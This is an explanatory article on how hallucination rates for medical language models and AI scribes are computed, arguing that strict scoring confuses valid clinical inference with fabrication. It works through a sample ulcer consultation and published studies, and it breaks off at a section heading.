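# Clinical Inference and Fabrication in Hallucination Scores for Medical Language Models

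## What separates clinical inference from fabrication?

Hospitals and clinics increasingly use large language models to write medical text, such as consultation notes, discharge summaries and letters to other doctors. These models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce statements with no basis in the material they received. Evaluators now commonly use a model's hallucination rate to judge whether it is fit for use. A strict rule counts every statement that the source text does not explicitly make as a hallucination. Under that rule, a diagnosis that any doctor would draw from the patient's symptoms counts the same as an allergy that the model made up.

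### A consultation without a diagnosis

A sample consultation in Augnito Research's *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) shows why clinical inference is hard to distinguish from fabrication. A man tells his doctor that he has had a burning pain in the upper middle of his stomach for about three weeks. It comes mostly after meals, sometimes wakes him at night, and travels up into his chest. Antacids help only briefly. He has taken 400 mg of ibuprofen nearly every day for six months for a bad knee, not always with food, and he drinks a glass of wine most evenings. He takes Zestril for his blood pressure, and penicillin once gave him a rash. His father had stomach problems, apparently ulcers.

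The doctor examines him, finds the upper abdomen tender, and orders blood tests and a breath test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that can cause ulcers. The doctor also stops the ibuprofen, starts a proton pump inhibitor (a drug that reduces stomach acid), and asks him to come back in four weeks. When the man asks whether it is serious, the doctor says they need to do some tests. The doctor never names a diagnosis for the pain.

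The note that a language model wrote from this conversation lists two conditions. Peptic ulcer disease is an open sore in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. In gastroesophageal reflux disease (GERD), stomach acid rises into the gullet.

An ambient scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. According to *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance from the MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, these products are increasingly based on large language models. Ambient scribes have spread quickly. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) examined the 2,784 US hospitals that keep their records on software from Epic, the country's largest vendor. By June 2025, 62.6% belonged to a health system that had installed or was installing an ambient tool.

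An AI scribe does more than transcribe speech. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells buyers to ask whether a product takes its summary directly from the transcript or combines information into new text. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians calls scribes "inference machines", since even a summary that adds nothing depends on judging what is important enough to keep.

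Some parts of a clinical note need more interpretation than others. The sample note follows the SOAP format, which the physician Larry Weed devised about half a century ago. The format has four parts: subjective, objective, assessment and plan. The subjective part records what the patient reports, and the objective part records what the clinician observes or measures. StatPearls, a medical reference work, gives the example of a patient's "stomach pain", a symptom and therefore subjective, and tenderness when the clinician presses on the abdomen, a sign and therefore objective. The plan lists tests, treatments, referrals and advice. In the assessment, the clinician combines the subjective and objective evidence to arrive at a diagnosis, ranks the alternatives by likelihood, and explains the ranking.

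A scribe can write most of the sample note's subjective, objective and plan sections by tidying up what people said. The assessment is harder because nobody spoke the sentence that belongs there. The scribe could record only the high blood pressure, which the doctor mentioned. It could restate the complaint as "upper abdominal pain". Or it could use the symptoms, the ibuprofen and the choice of tests to infer what the doctor probably had in mind.

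That last option involves two inferences, one about what is wrong with the patient and one about what the doctor thinks is wrong. Here they agree, since a doctor who tests for an ulcer-causing bacterium and stops a drug known to irritate the stomach is very likely thinking about ulcers. In other cases they can differ, and a scribe can get either one wrong. NHS England's guidance warns of software that mistakes a patient's hypothetical remark for a confirmed diagnosis.

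### What "hallucination" means

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "hallucination" in text-generation research to machine translation, where it referred to translations unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers working on automatic summaries then adapted it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) called a summary hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the input document.

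They divided hallucinations into two types. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document. For example, one system read a news article about the London mayoral race and called Sadiq Khan, a likely candidate, a "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the document does not contain. Later researchers narrowed the intrinsic type to statements that contradict the source. This is now the usual meaning, but usage still varies. In *HalluLens* (2025), a set of hallucination tests, "extrinsic" refers to the model's training data and not to a source document.

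Maynez and colleagues do not count paraphrases, or anything a reader can infer from the document, as hallucinations. This proviso matters a good deal for medicine, and it makes the definition that Augnito's paper cites as its formal starting point looser than the strict rule.

How much looser depends on what knowledge a reader may use in making the inference. Maynez and colleagues imagine an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of President without connecting the two. They would call "President Obama" in a journalist's summary of that article an intrinsic hallucination, because the connection came from the journalist's own knowledge. The diagnosis of peptic ulcer disease looks similar, since the details are in the transcript but connecting them takes medical training. The diagnosis is a hallucination if inference means what the text establishes by itself, but acceptable if it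 means what a trained reader would conclude from the text.

The same study measured how often additions were true. Three annotators read summaries of 500 BBC articles, some by four automatic systems and some by BBC journalists. All three agreed on at least one extrinsic hallucination in 63% to 72% of the automatic summaries, depending on the system, and in 73% of the journalists' summaries. The journalists had added things they knew that were not in the article, and the researchers presumed these additions were accurate. More than 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were factually wrong.

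Treating every addition as an error would therefore have been a decent shortcut for those systems. They were small models from before 2020 that wrote one-sentence news summaries, so the figure is weak evidence about a scribe in 2026. Maynez and colleagues nevertheless favoured accepting additions that improve a summary and agree with both the document and background knowledge, though they reported no consensus in their field about tolerating true additions. Ji and colleagues' *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also said that correct additions could improve a summary, and noted that little work evaluated them explicitly.

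### Faithful to the source, true of the world

*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines faithfulness as consistency with a given source and factuality as agreement with the real world.

An output can be true but unfaithful to its source, or the reverse. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. The reply is true, but a summarisation researcher might well call it a hallucination because it departs from the passage. Conversely, if the man in the sample consultation misremembers which drug gave him the rash, a note that records a penicillin allergy is faithful to the conversation but wrong.

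Faithfulness is easier to test than factuality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains that checking factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, while checking faithfulness to the source requires only the evidence the model was supposed to use. For a consultation, testers have the transcript but usually don't know the patient's true condition.

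Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to declare its "reference world", meaning whatever the evaluator treats as the truth, along with a policy for settling conflicts between sources. Each claim then comes out as true, false or unknown. Their scheme helps with the ulcer:

- If the transcript is the whole world, "peptic ulcer disease" is unknown. Nothing in the conversation confirms it or rules it out.
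- If the world is the patient's actual stomach, the answer depends on investigations that nobody has yet done.
- If the world includes what a trained clinician would conclude from this conversation, the claim has support, at least as a working diagnosis.

Liu and colleagues count an output as a hallucination only if it contains a false claim, and they ask evaluators to mark claims they cannot evaluate as unknown or ambiguous. The strict rule has no such category, so it groups unknown claims with false ones. Liu and colleagues also ask evaluators to distinguish "X is true" from "X is likely true". Doctors rely on this distinction all the time, and the sample note loses it by listing peptic ulcer disease without "likely".

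Some medical researchers define hallucination without reference to the source. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, define a medical hallucination as any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content. By that definition, a sound working diagnosis is not a hallucination, even if no one said it aloud.

A claim's absence from the source is therefore weak evidence about its quality. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) points out that extrinsic hallucinations can often contain accurate information from outside the source. They can also be useful. For example, the plan in the sample note recommends a regimen without penicillin if the *H. pylori* test is positive. The doctor never discussed antibiotics, but the standard treatment includes amoxicillin, a penicillin, and this patient has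 reacted to penicillin before. The addition could spare him a second reaction.

Suppose the note had added a family history of colorectal cancer, which nobody mentioned either. It could lead to unnecessary examinations, and later clinicians could copy it from record to record. A check that looks only for explicit statements in the transcript gives the antibiotic warning and the invented cancer history the same mark.

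### The five tiers

*Beyond Literal Summarization* tries to separate clinical inference from fabrication with a five-tier scale that runs from claims that repeat the source to claims that conflict with it.

| Tier | Relation to the source | Example | Strict rule | Augnito's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct statement | Repeats a stated fact | Penicillin allergy, with rash | Supported | Supported |
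| 2. Rewording | Gives the same fact in other words | "Lisinopril", where the patient said "Zestril" | Hallucinated | Supported |
| 3. Inference | Draws a conclusion from stated facts | Peptic ulcer disease | Hallucinated | Supported |
| 4. Overreach | Adds information with no basis | Family history of colorectal cancer | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| 5. Contradiction | Conflicts with a stated fact | Allergy to sulfonamides | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |

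Lisinopril is the generic name of the drug sold as Zestril, so the rewording adds no information, and a rule that penalises it is hard to defend. The ulcer diagnosis does add information, but Augnito justifies it by citing the long use of ibuprofen, the pattern of symptoms, the father's history and the doctor's decision to test for *H. pylori*. The cancer history and the allergy to sulfonamides, a group of drugs that includes some antibiotics, are invented examples that do not appear in the sample note.

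The lower tiers of the scale are not clearly separated. The paper's full name for the fourth tier is "speculated overreach", which suggests an inference pushed too far, but the tier is described as information with no inferential basis, which is fabrication. Elsewhere the paper illustrates the same tier with a patient who reports no family history and a note that records a family history of diabetes, which reads like a contradiction. The sulfonamide example has the opposite problem. The patient, asked about drug allergies, named only penicillin, so a second allergy contradicts his answer only if the answer was complete. These ambiguities don't affect the count because overreach and contradiction receive the same verdict.

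The border between inference and overreach does affect it, and the scale has a gap there. The pain and slight weight loss in this transcript give stomach cancer some basis, but not nearly enough for a doctor to record it as the diagnosis. That diagnosis fits neither the tier for reasonable conclusions nor the tier for claims with no basis.

### The two costs

The paper's thesis is that merging the inference and overreach tiers into a single category of hallucination has two serious consequences.

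If developers penalise a model for valid clinical inference, they risk overcorrection. Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) or changes to the model's instructions may then suppress clinical reasoning that the note needs. The resulting notes would be faithful to the transcript but clinically incomplete, and potentially dangerous.

Inflated hallucination scores also make the evaluation invalid. They misrepresent how well a model performs, so people draw incorrect conclusions about whether it is suitable for clinical deployment.

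Augnito has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells clinical documentation software. In an interview with Chowdhry (2025), published as *Augnito*, its chief executive, Rustom Lawyer, said that its products include an ambient scribe, Omni AI Scribe, and that its customers include over 500 hospitals and 15,000 clinicians. The Week's *This AI-powered app notes down doctor-patient talks in real time* (2023) covered an earlier scribe app, Ambient. Any rule that accepts inferences will make scribes, including Augnito's, look better. The difference between a working diagnosis and an invented allergy is clear from the transcript, regardless of who points it out, but the company's word is not enough to establish the size of the two drawbacks.

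Each harm also needs its own kind of evidence. Overcorrection is a prediction about how models will change, so testing it requires tuning a model against a strict score and checking what disappears from its notes. The charge of invalid evaluation requires showing both that the scores are inflated and that someone makes a worse decision because of them. The paper's experiment scores the same notes under a strict rule and under one that accepts inference, so it provides evidence only about inflation.

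## How is a hallucination rate computed, and where does inference become an error?

To compute a hallucination rate, evaluators split the model's output into claims, meaning single checkable statements, and compare each claim with the source. They label it supported or hallucinated, then divide the number of hallucinated claims by a total. For "peptic ulcer disease" in the sample note, an accurate comparison finds that nobody in the consultation said it. The diagnosis becomes an error at the labelling step, when the scoring rule classes a claim nobody said as hallucinated. The other steps can change the rate several-fold, even for the same note.

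### Splitting the output into claims

The assessment in the sample note has four items: peptic ulcer disease, a reminder to rule out *H. pylori*, GERD and high blood pressure. A language model usually splits the text into claims, and here it should produce four. But the first item is only the name of a condition, so the model could turn it into "the patient has peptic ulcer disease", "the patient may have peptic ulcer disease" or "the doctor diagnosed peptic ulcer disease", and these claims need different evidence.

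The splitter can also add or lose words. *Beyond Literal Summarization* lists the claim as "NSAID induced" peptic ulcer disease (NSAIDs are painkillers such as ibuprofen), although the note's assessment gives no cause. If the splitter drops "rule out" from the second item, a plan to test for an infection becomes a claim that the patient has one.

Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, measured how much a score can change when only the method of splitting answers into claims changes. They took 300 patient questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply. A language model expanded each doctor's reply with explanations and some empathy, under instructions not to change the advice. The researchers then checked the expanded answers against the original replies, using the same checking model with three splitting methods: FActScore, which its developers built around biographies;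 VeriScore, which tries to extract only verifiable claims; and MedScore, the researchers' own method for medical answers.

| Splitting method | Claims per answer | Supported by the doctor's reply | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.60 | 80.94% | 19.06% |
| MedScore | 13.62 | 93.35% | 6.65% |
| VeriScore | 3.87 | 94.41% | 5.59% |

FActScore produced the most claims, but many were invalid. One answer said that the patient's doctors may recommend a specialist if certain tests are rare or uncommon. FActScore's claims included "The tests are rare" and "The tests are uncommon", which the answer never asserted. Two annotators manually reviewed three answers, a tiny sample, and judged only 14 of FActScore's 75 claims valid, against 28 of MedScore's 39. VeriScore, by contrast, found no claims at all in 44 of the 300 answers, and Huang and colleagues left those answers out of its average.

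Repetition also distorts the count. If the splitter turns one diagnosis into "the patient has an ulcer", "the ulcer is peptic" and "the patient has peptic ulcer disease", a single inference counts as three hallucinations under a strict rule.

Some pipelines also split the source into facts. In the framework that *Beyond Literal Summarization* describes, a model extracts a list of facts from the transcript, and the judge checks the note's claims against that list. The list may be incomplete. *FactEHR* (2024), a dataset for evaluating factuality in clinical notes, found that the number of facts extracted varied significantly between language models and between types of note. The facts were mostly accurate, but many lists left out significant portions of the original. If a list omitted the ibuprofen, the judge would lack one of the best reasons for suspecting an ulcer and might reject the diagnosis,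 even if it accepts inference.

### Comparing each claim with the source

The oldest automatic methods count shared words. BLEU measures how many of the output's words and short word sequences also occur in a reference text. ROUGE is a similar family of measures, and one of them, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. The reference is usually a note or summary that a person wrote, not the transcript. "Peptic ulcer disease" therefore matches perfectly if that person used the same three words, but not at all if they wrote "PUD". In the transcript, the closest match is "ulcers", which the patient said about his father and the doctor said about *H. pylori*.

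Word overlap with a reference note is a poor measure of whether an output is true. If the note reads "allergic to penicillin", the output "allergic to sulfonamides" names the wrong drug but matches on two of its three words. It scores higher than "penicillin allergy", which only rewords the note but matches on one of its two words.

BERTScore is meant to avoid this problem by comparing numerical representations of the words' meanings, so that synonyms can match, but it still measures resemblance to a reference. According to *MORQA*, a benchmark of medical question answering in English and Chinese, all three measures often fail to distinguish between high-quality outputs, since many medical questions have several valid answers.

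A system can also score higher than another on word overlap but lower on factual consistency. Piya and Beheshti (2026), in *AgenticSum*, tested a system that drafts a clinical summary, looks for unsupported sentences and rewrites them. On summaries of consultations, it scored 24.99 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap, against 10.70 for their earlier system, ConTextual. But ConTextual scored higher when a language model graded the summaries for factual consistency, with 4.67 out of 5 against 3.99. Neither score is a hallucination rate, because neither counts individual claims.

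An entailment model addresses the question more directly. It predicts whether one passage implies another, contradicts it, or does neither, which is labeled "neutral". The neutral label resembles the "unknown" verdict that Liu and colleagues propose, and it fits the ulcer example if implication means certainty. When evaluators reduce the three labels to "entailed" and "not entailed", they no longer separate neutral claims from contradicted ones.

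Many recent evaluations use an LLM judge, a language model that receives the source, the output and written grading instructions. *FactEHR* used GPT-4o as its judge after the model performed well on four of five entailment test sets. An LLM judge can recognise that Zestril is lisinopril, or that burning pain and six months of ibuprofen suggest an ulcer. The grading instructions determine whether it may use that knowledge.

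The choice of source affects the score with any comparison method. Using their own method of splitting text into claims, Huang and colleagues found that the doctors' replies supported 93% of the claims, while passages that a search tool retrieved from medical literature supported only 63%. The checking model rejected true claims mainly because the search had not found a relevant passage.

### Turning "not stated" into "hallucinated"

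Under a strict prompt, a capable judge marks the ulcer as a hallucination because the criterion is whether someone said it, and nobody did. The judge may be able to tell that a clinician would draw the same conclusion, but the criterion doesn't cover that. A stronger judge should apply the criterion more reliably, so using one won't stop the diagnosis from being marked as a hallucination. *Beyond Literal Summarization* likewise attributes the problem to the definition of correctness, not the choice of evaluator.

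In their annotation prompt, Piya and Beheshti tell the model not to infer missing information or use clinical knowledge, reasoning or common sense. The model must label any statement that requires inference "Not Entailed". They set these rules to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to accept a statement because it fits what one already believes.

The worked example shows why someone might want such a prompt. The source describes a patient with headaches that began ten days earlier, a mass inside the skull, and a pending pathology result. The generated summary made the patient ten years old, added metastatic disease, and reported the pending result as a benign tumour. The detector caught all three errors. It also rejected the patient's gender as unspecified, although the source refers to the patient as "he" and a reader needs no medical training to make that inference.

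The damage a strict label does depends on the task, and it is small when a clinician has already done the thinking. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied nurses who dictated their notes at a hospital in Taiwan. Speech recognition software transcribed the dictation, and GPT-4o sorted the content into four fields: data, action, response and teaching. The researchers counted any generated content that the reference transcript did not support as hallucinated. An evaluation tool called RAGAS split each note into claims and checked them, and GPT-4o also served as the judge.

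That definition suits the study, which tested whether the model put the nurse's words into the right format without altering, inferring or omitting clinical facts. Adding "peptic ulcer disease" to a dictation that described only stomach pain would be an error, however plausible the diagnosis. The measure can't detect omissions, though, because it checks only what the note contains. It also counts some speech recognition errors as hallucinations. The rate was 8.98% with the speech recogniser the team started with, before they trained it on nursing speech, and 2.35% when GPT-4o worked from human transcripts. In some of the cases counted in the higher rate, GPT-4o may have faithfully copied a word that the recogniser got wrong.

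A strict rule also makes sense when the source is a textbook paragraph that should contain the answer. In *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks*, Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026) had Llama-70B-Instruct write questions and answers from such paragraphs, and medically trained annotators checked the results. In the introduction, they call for a test that penalises any addition the paragraph does not support. They wanted to find out whether a model can work from the text it is given, since a good score on an older benchmark may only show that the questions were in its training data. Under this rule, a true fact from another chapter would count against the model, which is reasonable in a reading test.

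Even there, a ban on everything unstated isn't a perfect fit. Some of the questions require "multi-hop" reasoning, which combines several pieces of information, so the ban could penalise the reasoning they are supposed to test. The paper's formal definition of hallucination is also much broader than the one in its introduction, and includes false, inaccurate, irrelevant and nonsensical content, as well as failure to follow instructions. Colelough and colleagues found hallucinations in 1,090 of 5,543 answers (19.7%), but that figure doesn't separate true additions from false medical claims.

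AgenticSum used the same annotation prompt for two tasks, and it suits the first better than the second. The first task was to summarise hospital records. These normally contain the doctors' diagnoses, so a new diagnosis in the summary is suspect, and banning clinical knowledge is a defensible precaution. The second task was to write SOAP summaries of conversations between patients and doctors. If the doctor never names the condition, as in the sample consultation, the ban leaves the model with no acceptable diagnosis to write in the assessment.

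Hallucination scores are least suited to tasks that ask for a diagnosis. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) had models reason step by step about clinical text. For part of the study, OpenAI's o3 judged the written reasoning on three tasks, one that predicted deaths and two that asked for a diagnosis. A single yes-or-no label covered both claims that the patient's record did not support and claims that were medically false. The judging prompt gives "a diagnosis not in the Input" as an example of hallucination. Read literally, this would count a correct answer such as "peptic ulcer disease" as a hallucination if the input did not name the disease.

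The judge probably did not apply the strict instruction in its prompt literally, since it flagged only 7.7% of GPT-4o's responses and the prompt also gave it the correct answer as a reference. Judges don't always follow such instructions exactly, especially when the rest of the prompt conflicts with them, and this makes the score harder to interpret. A clinical expert reviewed a random subset of 200 cases and agreed with 97.22% of the judge's hallucination flags. But the expert used the same criteria, so the agreement is weak evidence that the criteria were right.

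A combined label can still serve as a general warning, because someone who relies on a model's reasoning should distrust it whether it invents a laboratory value or misstates a drug's risks. But a developer fixing the model needs to know which of the two happened, and whether the flagged claim was really an error.

### Dividing by a total

Let *m* be the number of claims in the output. Among the claims that the judge flags, let *w* be the rewordings, *i* the valid inferences, and *f* the fabrications and contradictions. Then:

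**strict rate = (w + i + f) / m**

An inference-accepting rule, which counts rewordings and valid inferences as supported, gives *f* / *m* if the judge sorts every claim correctly. The difference between the two rates is (*w* + *i*) / *m*. Because *w* depends on how literally the judge reads, one judge might flag "lisinopril" while another might let it pass under the same rule.

In a made-up example, a model writes ten notes containing 400 claims in 160 sentences. A strict judge flags 20 rewordings, 28 valid inferences and 12 fabrications, so the strict rate is 60/400, or 15%. The 60 flagged claims are in 40 sentences, and every note contains at least one flagged claim. The 12 fabrications are in eight sentences across three notes.

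| Unit | Total | Flagged under the strict rule | Containing a fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 400 | 60 (15%) | 12 (3%) |
| Sentences | 160 | 40 (25%) | 8 (5%) |
| Notes | 10 | 10 (100%) | 3 (30%) |

The same ten notes can have a hallucination rate anywhere from 3% to 100%, depending on the rule for what counts as an error and the unit being counted. The strict per-note rate is especially uninformative because it reaches 100% when every note contains one diagnosis that nobody said aloud, even if the model invented nothing.

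The nursing study shows the effect of the unit with real data. Su and colleagues tested 327 dictations. With the trained speech recogniser, the mean hallucination rate was 2.51%, the figure in the paper's abstract. But 26 of the notes, or 7.95%, contained at least one hallucination. It follows that in those 26 notes, nearly a third of the content on average lacked support. The dictations were short, averaging 37 Chinese characters plus a few English words and numbers, so a note may hold only a handful of claims and one bad claim weighs heavily. (The methods section describes the rate as a share of claims, while a footnote to the results calls it a share of tokens, the word fragments that language models process.)

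Changing the unit reverses a comparison in that study. Notes from human transcripts had a lower mean hallucination rate than notes from the trained recogniser (2.35% against 2.51%), but a larger share of them contained a hallucination (8.56% against 7.95%). Both differences are far too small to matter.

When the hallucination rate is the share of notes with at least one hallucination, longer notes score worse. If each claim has the same probability *p* of being hallucinated, independently of the others, the chance that a note with *m* claims contains at least one hallucination is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. With *p* at 1%, the chance is about 10% for a note of ten claims and 33% for a note of forty. Real errors cluster, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it shows why many notes can need correcting even when the rate per claim is low.

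The method of averaging also affects the rate. Suppose one note has one hallucination among five claims and another has none among 45. Averaging the two notes' rates gives 10%, but pooling the claims gives 1 in 50, or 2%. A published rate should therefore come with its unit, scoring rule and averaging method. Without them, readers can't sensibly compare the strict rate of about 35% of claims in *Beyond Literal Summarization* with the 1.47% of sentences that Asgari and colleagues reported in 2025.

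Huang and colleagues point out that this kind of scoring checks only the information present in a note and cannot measure what is missing. In the made-up example, deleting all 28 valid inferences would leave 32 flagged claims out of 372. The strict rate would fall from 15% to 8.6%, even though all 12 fabrications would still be in the notes.

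## How far does the rate fall when valid inference is accepted?

In Augnito's experiment, a strict judge flagged an average of 35.2% of claims as hallucinations. A judge that accepted rewordings and valid inferences flagged 9.1% of claims in the same notes, and human annotators flagged 10.4%. Augnito concludes that the extra flags came from the design of the evaluation rather than from errors in the notes. The fall is large enough that this is probably at least partly right, but the experiment changed several things besides the treatment of inference, and the near match with the annotators is weaker evidence than it seems.

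### The two judges

Augnito used a language model to write a SOAP note from each of 100 anonymised consultation transcripts. The strict judge checked the notes' claims against facts from the transcripts. It took the wording literally and compared each claim only with the facts filed under the same section of the note.

Augnito then rebuilt the judge and scored the same notes again. It made four changes:

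- A new prompt told the judge to accept a claim if the transcript stated it, if it was a paraphrase or medical equivalent, or if a trained clinician would reasonably infer it from the symptoms.
- The judge could draw on SNOMED CT (a standard vocabulary of clinical terms), ICD-10 (the World Health Organization's classification of diseases) and drug references.
- It compared each claim with facts from all four sections of the note.
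- It followed a five-step protocol that made hallucination the last resort.

Under the protocol, the judge first states the claim, then scans all the facts for a direct mention, a synonym or a paraphrase. If it finds one, it marks the claim as supported and stops. Otherwise, it checks whether the claim is a reasonable inference, a standard summary or a more technical term for something in the facts. If so, it also marks the claim as supported. Only a claim that fails both checks counts as a hallucination, and the judge must give a specific reason.

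The new judge still had to flag claims such as a specific dose with no equivalent in the facts, a test that nobody mentioned, or a diagnosis that the symptoms don't suggest.

Augnito describes three common kinds of claim that the strict judge flagged and the new one mostly accepted. Some were diagnoses, such as reflux disease in a patient with heartburn and regurgitation. Others were translations into medical language, such as "dyspnea on exertion" for a patient who gets breathless on the stairs. The rest were items of standard care, such as a blood sugar test for someone with classic symptoms of diabetes. The claims the new judge still flagged were mainly invented medical history and unsupported medications.

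### Seven false alarms in ten flags

Augnito treats the 24.8-point gap between the strict judge and the annotators as claims that the judge wrongly flagged and clinicians considered valid. This assumes that the judge also flagged everything the annotators did. If it did, one can calculate how often the strict judge was wrong.

Suppose the notes contain 1,000 claims. The strict judge flags 352 and the annotators flag 104. If all 104 are among the 352, the judge has flagged 248 claims that the annotators accepted. The annotators accepted 896 claims altogether, so:

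**share of acceptable claims wrongly flagged = 248 / 896 ≈ 28%**

**share of flags that are false alarms = 248 / 352 ≈ 70%**

A developer who looked into ten of the strict judge's flags would find about three real problems.

Assuming that the judge caught all 104 claims the annotators flagged favors the judge. If it missed 20 of them, 268 of its 352 flags, or 76%, would be false alarms. So 28% and 70% are the lowest possible figures if the annotators are right. Both are approximate, because Augnito averaged the rates of individual notes, while this calculation pools the claims.

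This estimate depends mostly on the annotators being right. If they overlooked errors, some of the "false alarms" were real errors. If 200 of the 1,000 claims actually contained errors and the strict judge caught them all, its false alarms would drop to 152, or 43% of its flags.

Augnito's annotators may have missed errors, which would make their 10.4% too low. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians reviewing clinical notes caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors Biro and colleagues had planted in them. If Augnito's annotators had done as badly, the true rate would be between 31% and 42%, and the strict judge's 35.2% would look about right. That is an extreme case, because people who check a note claim by claim should catch far more errors than people who read it through. Still, the argument that the strict rate is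 inflated depends heavily on the 10.4% being accurate.

### How much of the fall comes from inference?

Some of the strict judge's flags did not involve inference. For example, the judge could flag a penicillin allergy mentioned in the plan, even though the patient stated it outright, because that fact is filed under the subjective section. The claim is acceptable under a strict rule, so the error comes from how Augnito built the judge.

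Many other flags were for rewordings. Augnito's paper includes a table of 15 claims to illustrate the two judges' verdicts on the sample consultation. Both judges accept three claims and reject two. The other ten are claims that only the strict judge rejects, and five of those are rewordings:

- "nausea without emesis", where the patient said he had not vomited
- "postprandial and nocturnal pain", for pain after meals and at night
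- "retrosternal radiation", for burning that goes up into the chest
- a list of symptoms the patient denied, in medical terms
- "lisinopril", for Zestril

The other five are the two diagnoses, the plan to avoid penicillin, a suggested referral to a specialist, and the statement that the patient was "alert, in no acute distress".

Augnito did not report testing a judge that accepted rewordings but rejected inferences, which would be closer to what most people mean by strict. If the 26.1-point fall split between rewording and inference as evenly as those ten rows do, such a judge would have flagged about 22% of claims, and accepting inference would account for the drop from 22% to 9%. But ten rows from one note can't support that estimate. They are also atypical, because the strict judge rejects ten of the 13 claims in the table that come from the actual note, compared with an average of 35%.

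The five-step protocol may also have lowered the rate by making the judge more reluctant to flag anything. A judge that labels something a hallucination only as a last resort will flag less even if its grasp of medicine stays the same, though *Beyond Literal Summarization* attributes the fall to clinically informed criteria. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, minor differences in a prompt's wording can alter how strictly an LLM judge grades.

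*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three commercial scribes, measures this effect most clearly. Language models first searched the scribes' notes for possible errors. For a sample of 115 notes with 1,295 possible errors, the researchers then had the same model review each possible error twice, changing only the instructions. One version told the model to dismiss an alleged error if there was any defensible reason to. The other told it to uphold anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

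The model upheld 9.3% of the alleged errors under the first instruction and 79.0% under the second. The share of notes with at least one upheld error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Every error upheld under the first instruction was also upheld under the second. The choice of model mattered much less than the instruction. A model from another developer upheld 17.8% of the errors under the first instruction.

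This experiment doesn't isolate inference, because the alleged errors also included omissions and text in the wrong section. But it shows that an instruction about the burden of proof can change a rate by more than Augnito's whole effect. In the full audit, where two models and a tiebreaker applied the first instruction, the benefit of the doubt went most often to notes that allegedly recorded a plan or possibility as done or definite. Writing "peptic ulcer disease" without "likely" would be an error of this kind. The reviewers upheld only 4.5% of these allegations, compared with 32.2% of alleged errors in doses and measured values, which are easy to check against a transcript.

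In their paper on judges, Fox and colleagues describe Augnito's study as re-running one judge "under two criteria", which makes the comparison sound more controlled than it was. Augnito's results include no runs that add its changes one at a time, so they don't show the effect of accepting inference by itself.

### Similar averages, different claims

Augnito describes the 1.3-point gap between the new judge and the annotators as near parity with human judgment. The averages are close, but the judge and the annotators may not have flagged the same claims.

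Of 1,000 claims, the annotators flag 104 and the new judge flags 91. The number that both flag could be anything from 0 to 91.

| Claims flagged by both | Annotators' flags the judge misses | Judge's flags the annotators reject |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | 13 | 0 |
| 52 | 52 | 39 |
| 0 | 104 | 91 |

Every row of the table matches the published averages of 9.1% and 10.4%. Even in the best case, the judge misses 13 of the claims that the annotators flagged, or one in eight, and in the worst case it is useless. The true result is surely closer to the top row than the bottom, but the averages alone aren't enough to show how close.

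The middle row is realistic for at least one judge. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) compared a judge's flags with clinicians' labels sentence by sentence. They work at Suki AI, which also sells an ambient scribe. Three clinicians divided up 40 notes from ACI-bench, a public collection of consultations with expert-written notes, and labelled all 1,878 sentences without seeing the judge's output. The judge looked for a transcript quote to support each sentence. Its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 0.52 and rose to 0.57 after a review of the disagreements, which left 75 false alarms. If Augnito's new judge had a precision of 0.57, 52 of its 91 flags would be correct and it would miss the other 52 claims that the annotators flagged.

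Gupta and colleagues' result also partly supports Augnito's complaint about strict scoring. A judge that requires a quote raised a false alarm nearly half the time, which is high but below seven times in ten. The comparison is loose because the judges and notes were different, and people had written the notes.

Augnito also claims that the new judge is no more lenient than the strict one towards genuine fabrications and contradictions. The table of examples is weak evidence for this, because the only claims in it that both judges reject are the made-up cancer history and sulfonamide allergy, which are easy to spot.

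Judges that detect planted errors well can still do badly on natural ones. Gupta and colleagues inserted eleven kinds of defect into notes, one at a time, and their judges found 95% of the cases for the median kind of defect. But the judges that look for text in the wrong section found only 13% of the misplaced text that clinicians had marked.

The sample note contains subtler candidates. It gives the patient's age as 54, which nobody mentions in the consultation. It also records a "15 pack-year history" of smoking. A pack-year means smoking a pack a day for a year, and the patient said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years. The age could have come from his chart, but the pack-year figure requires an amount he never gave. The error matters because doctors use pack-years when deciding who should have lung cancer screening. Augnito's table lists neither claim as a hallucination. A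 judge that looks for reasons to accept claims could easily accept the smoking history, since "fifteen years" appears in the transcript.

### The human figure

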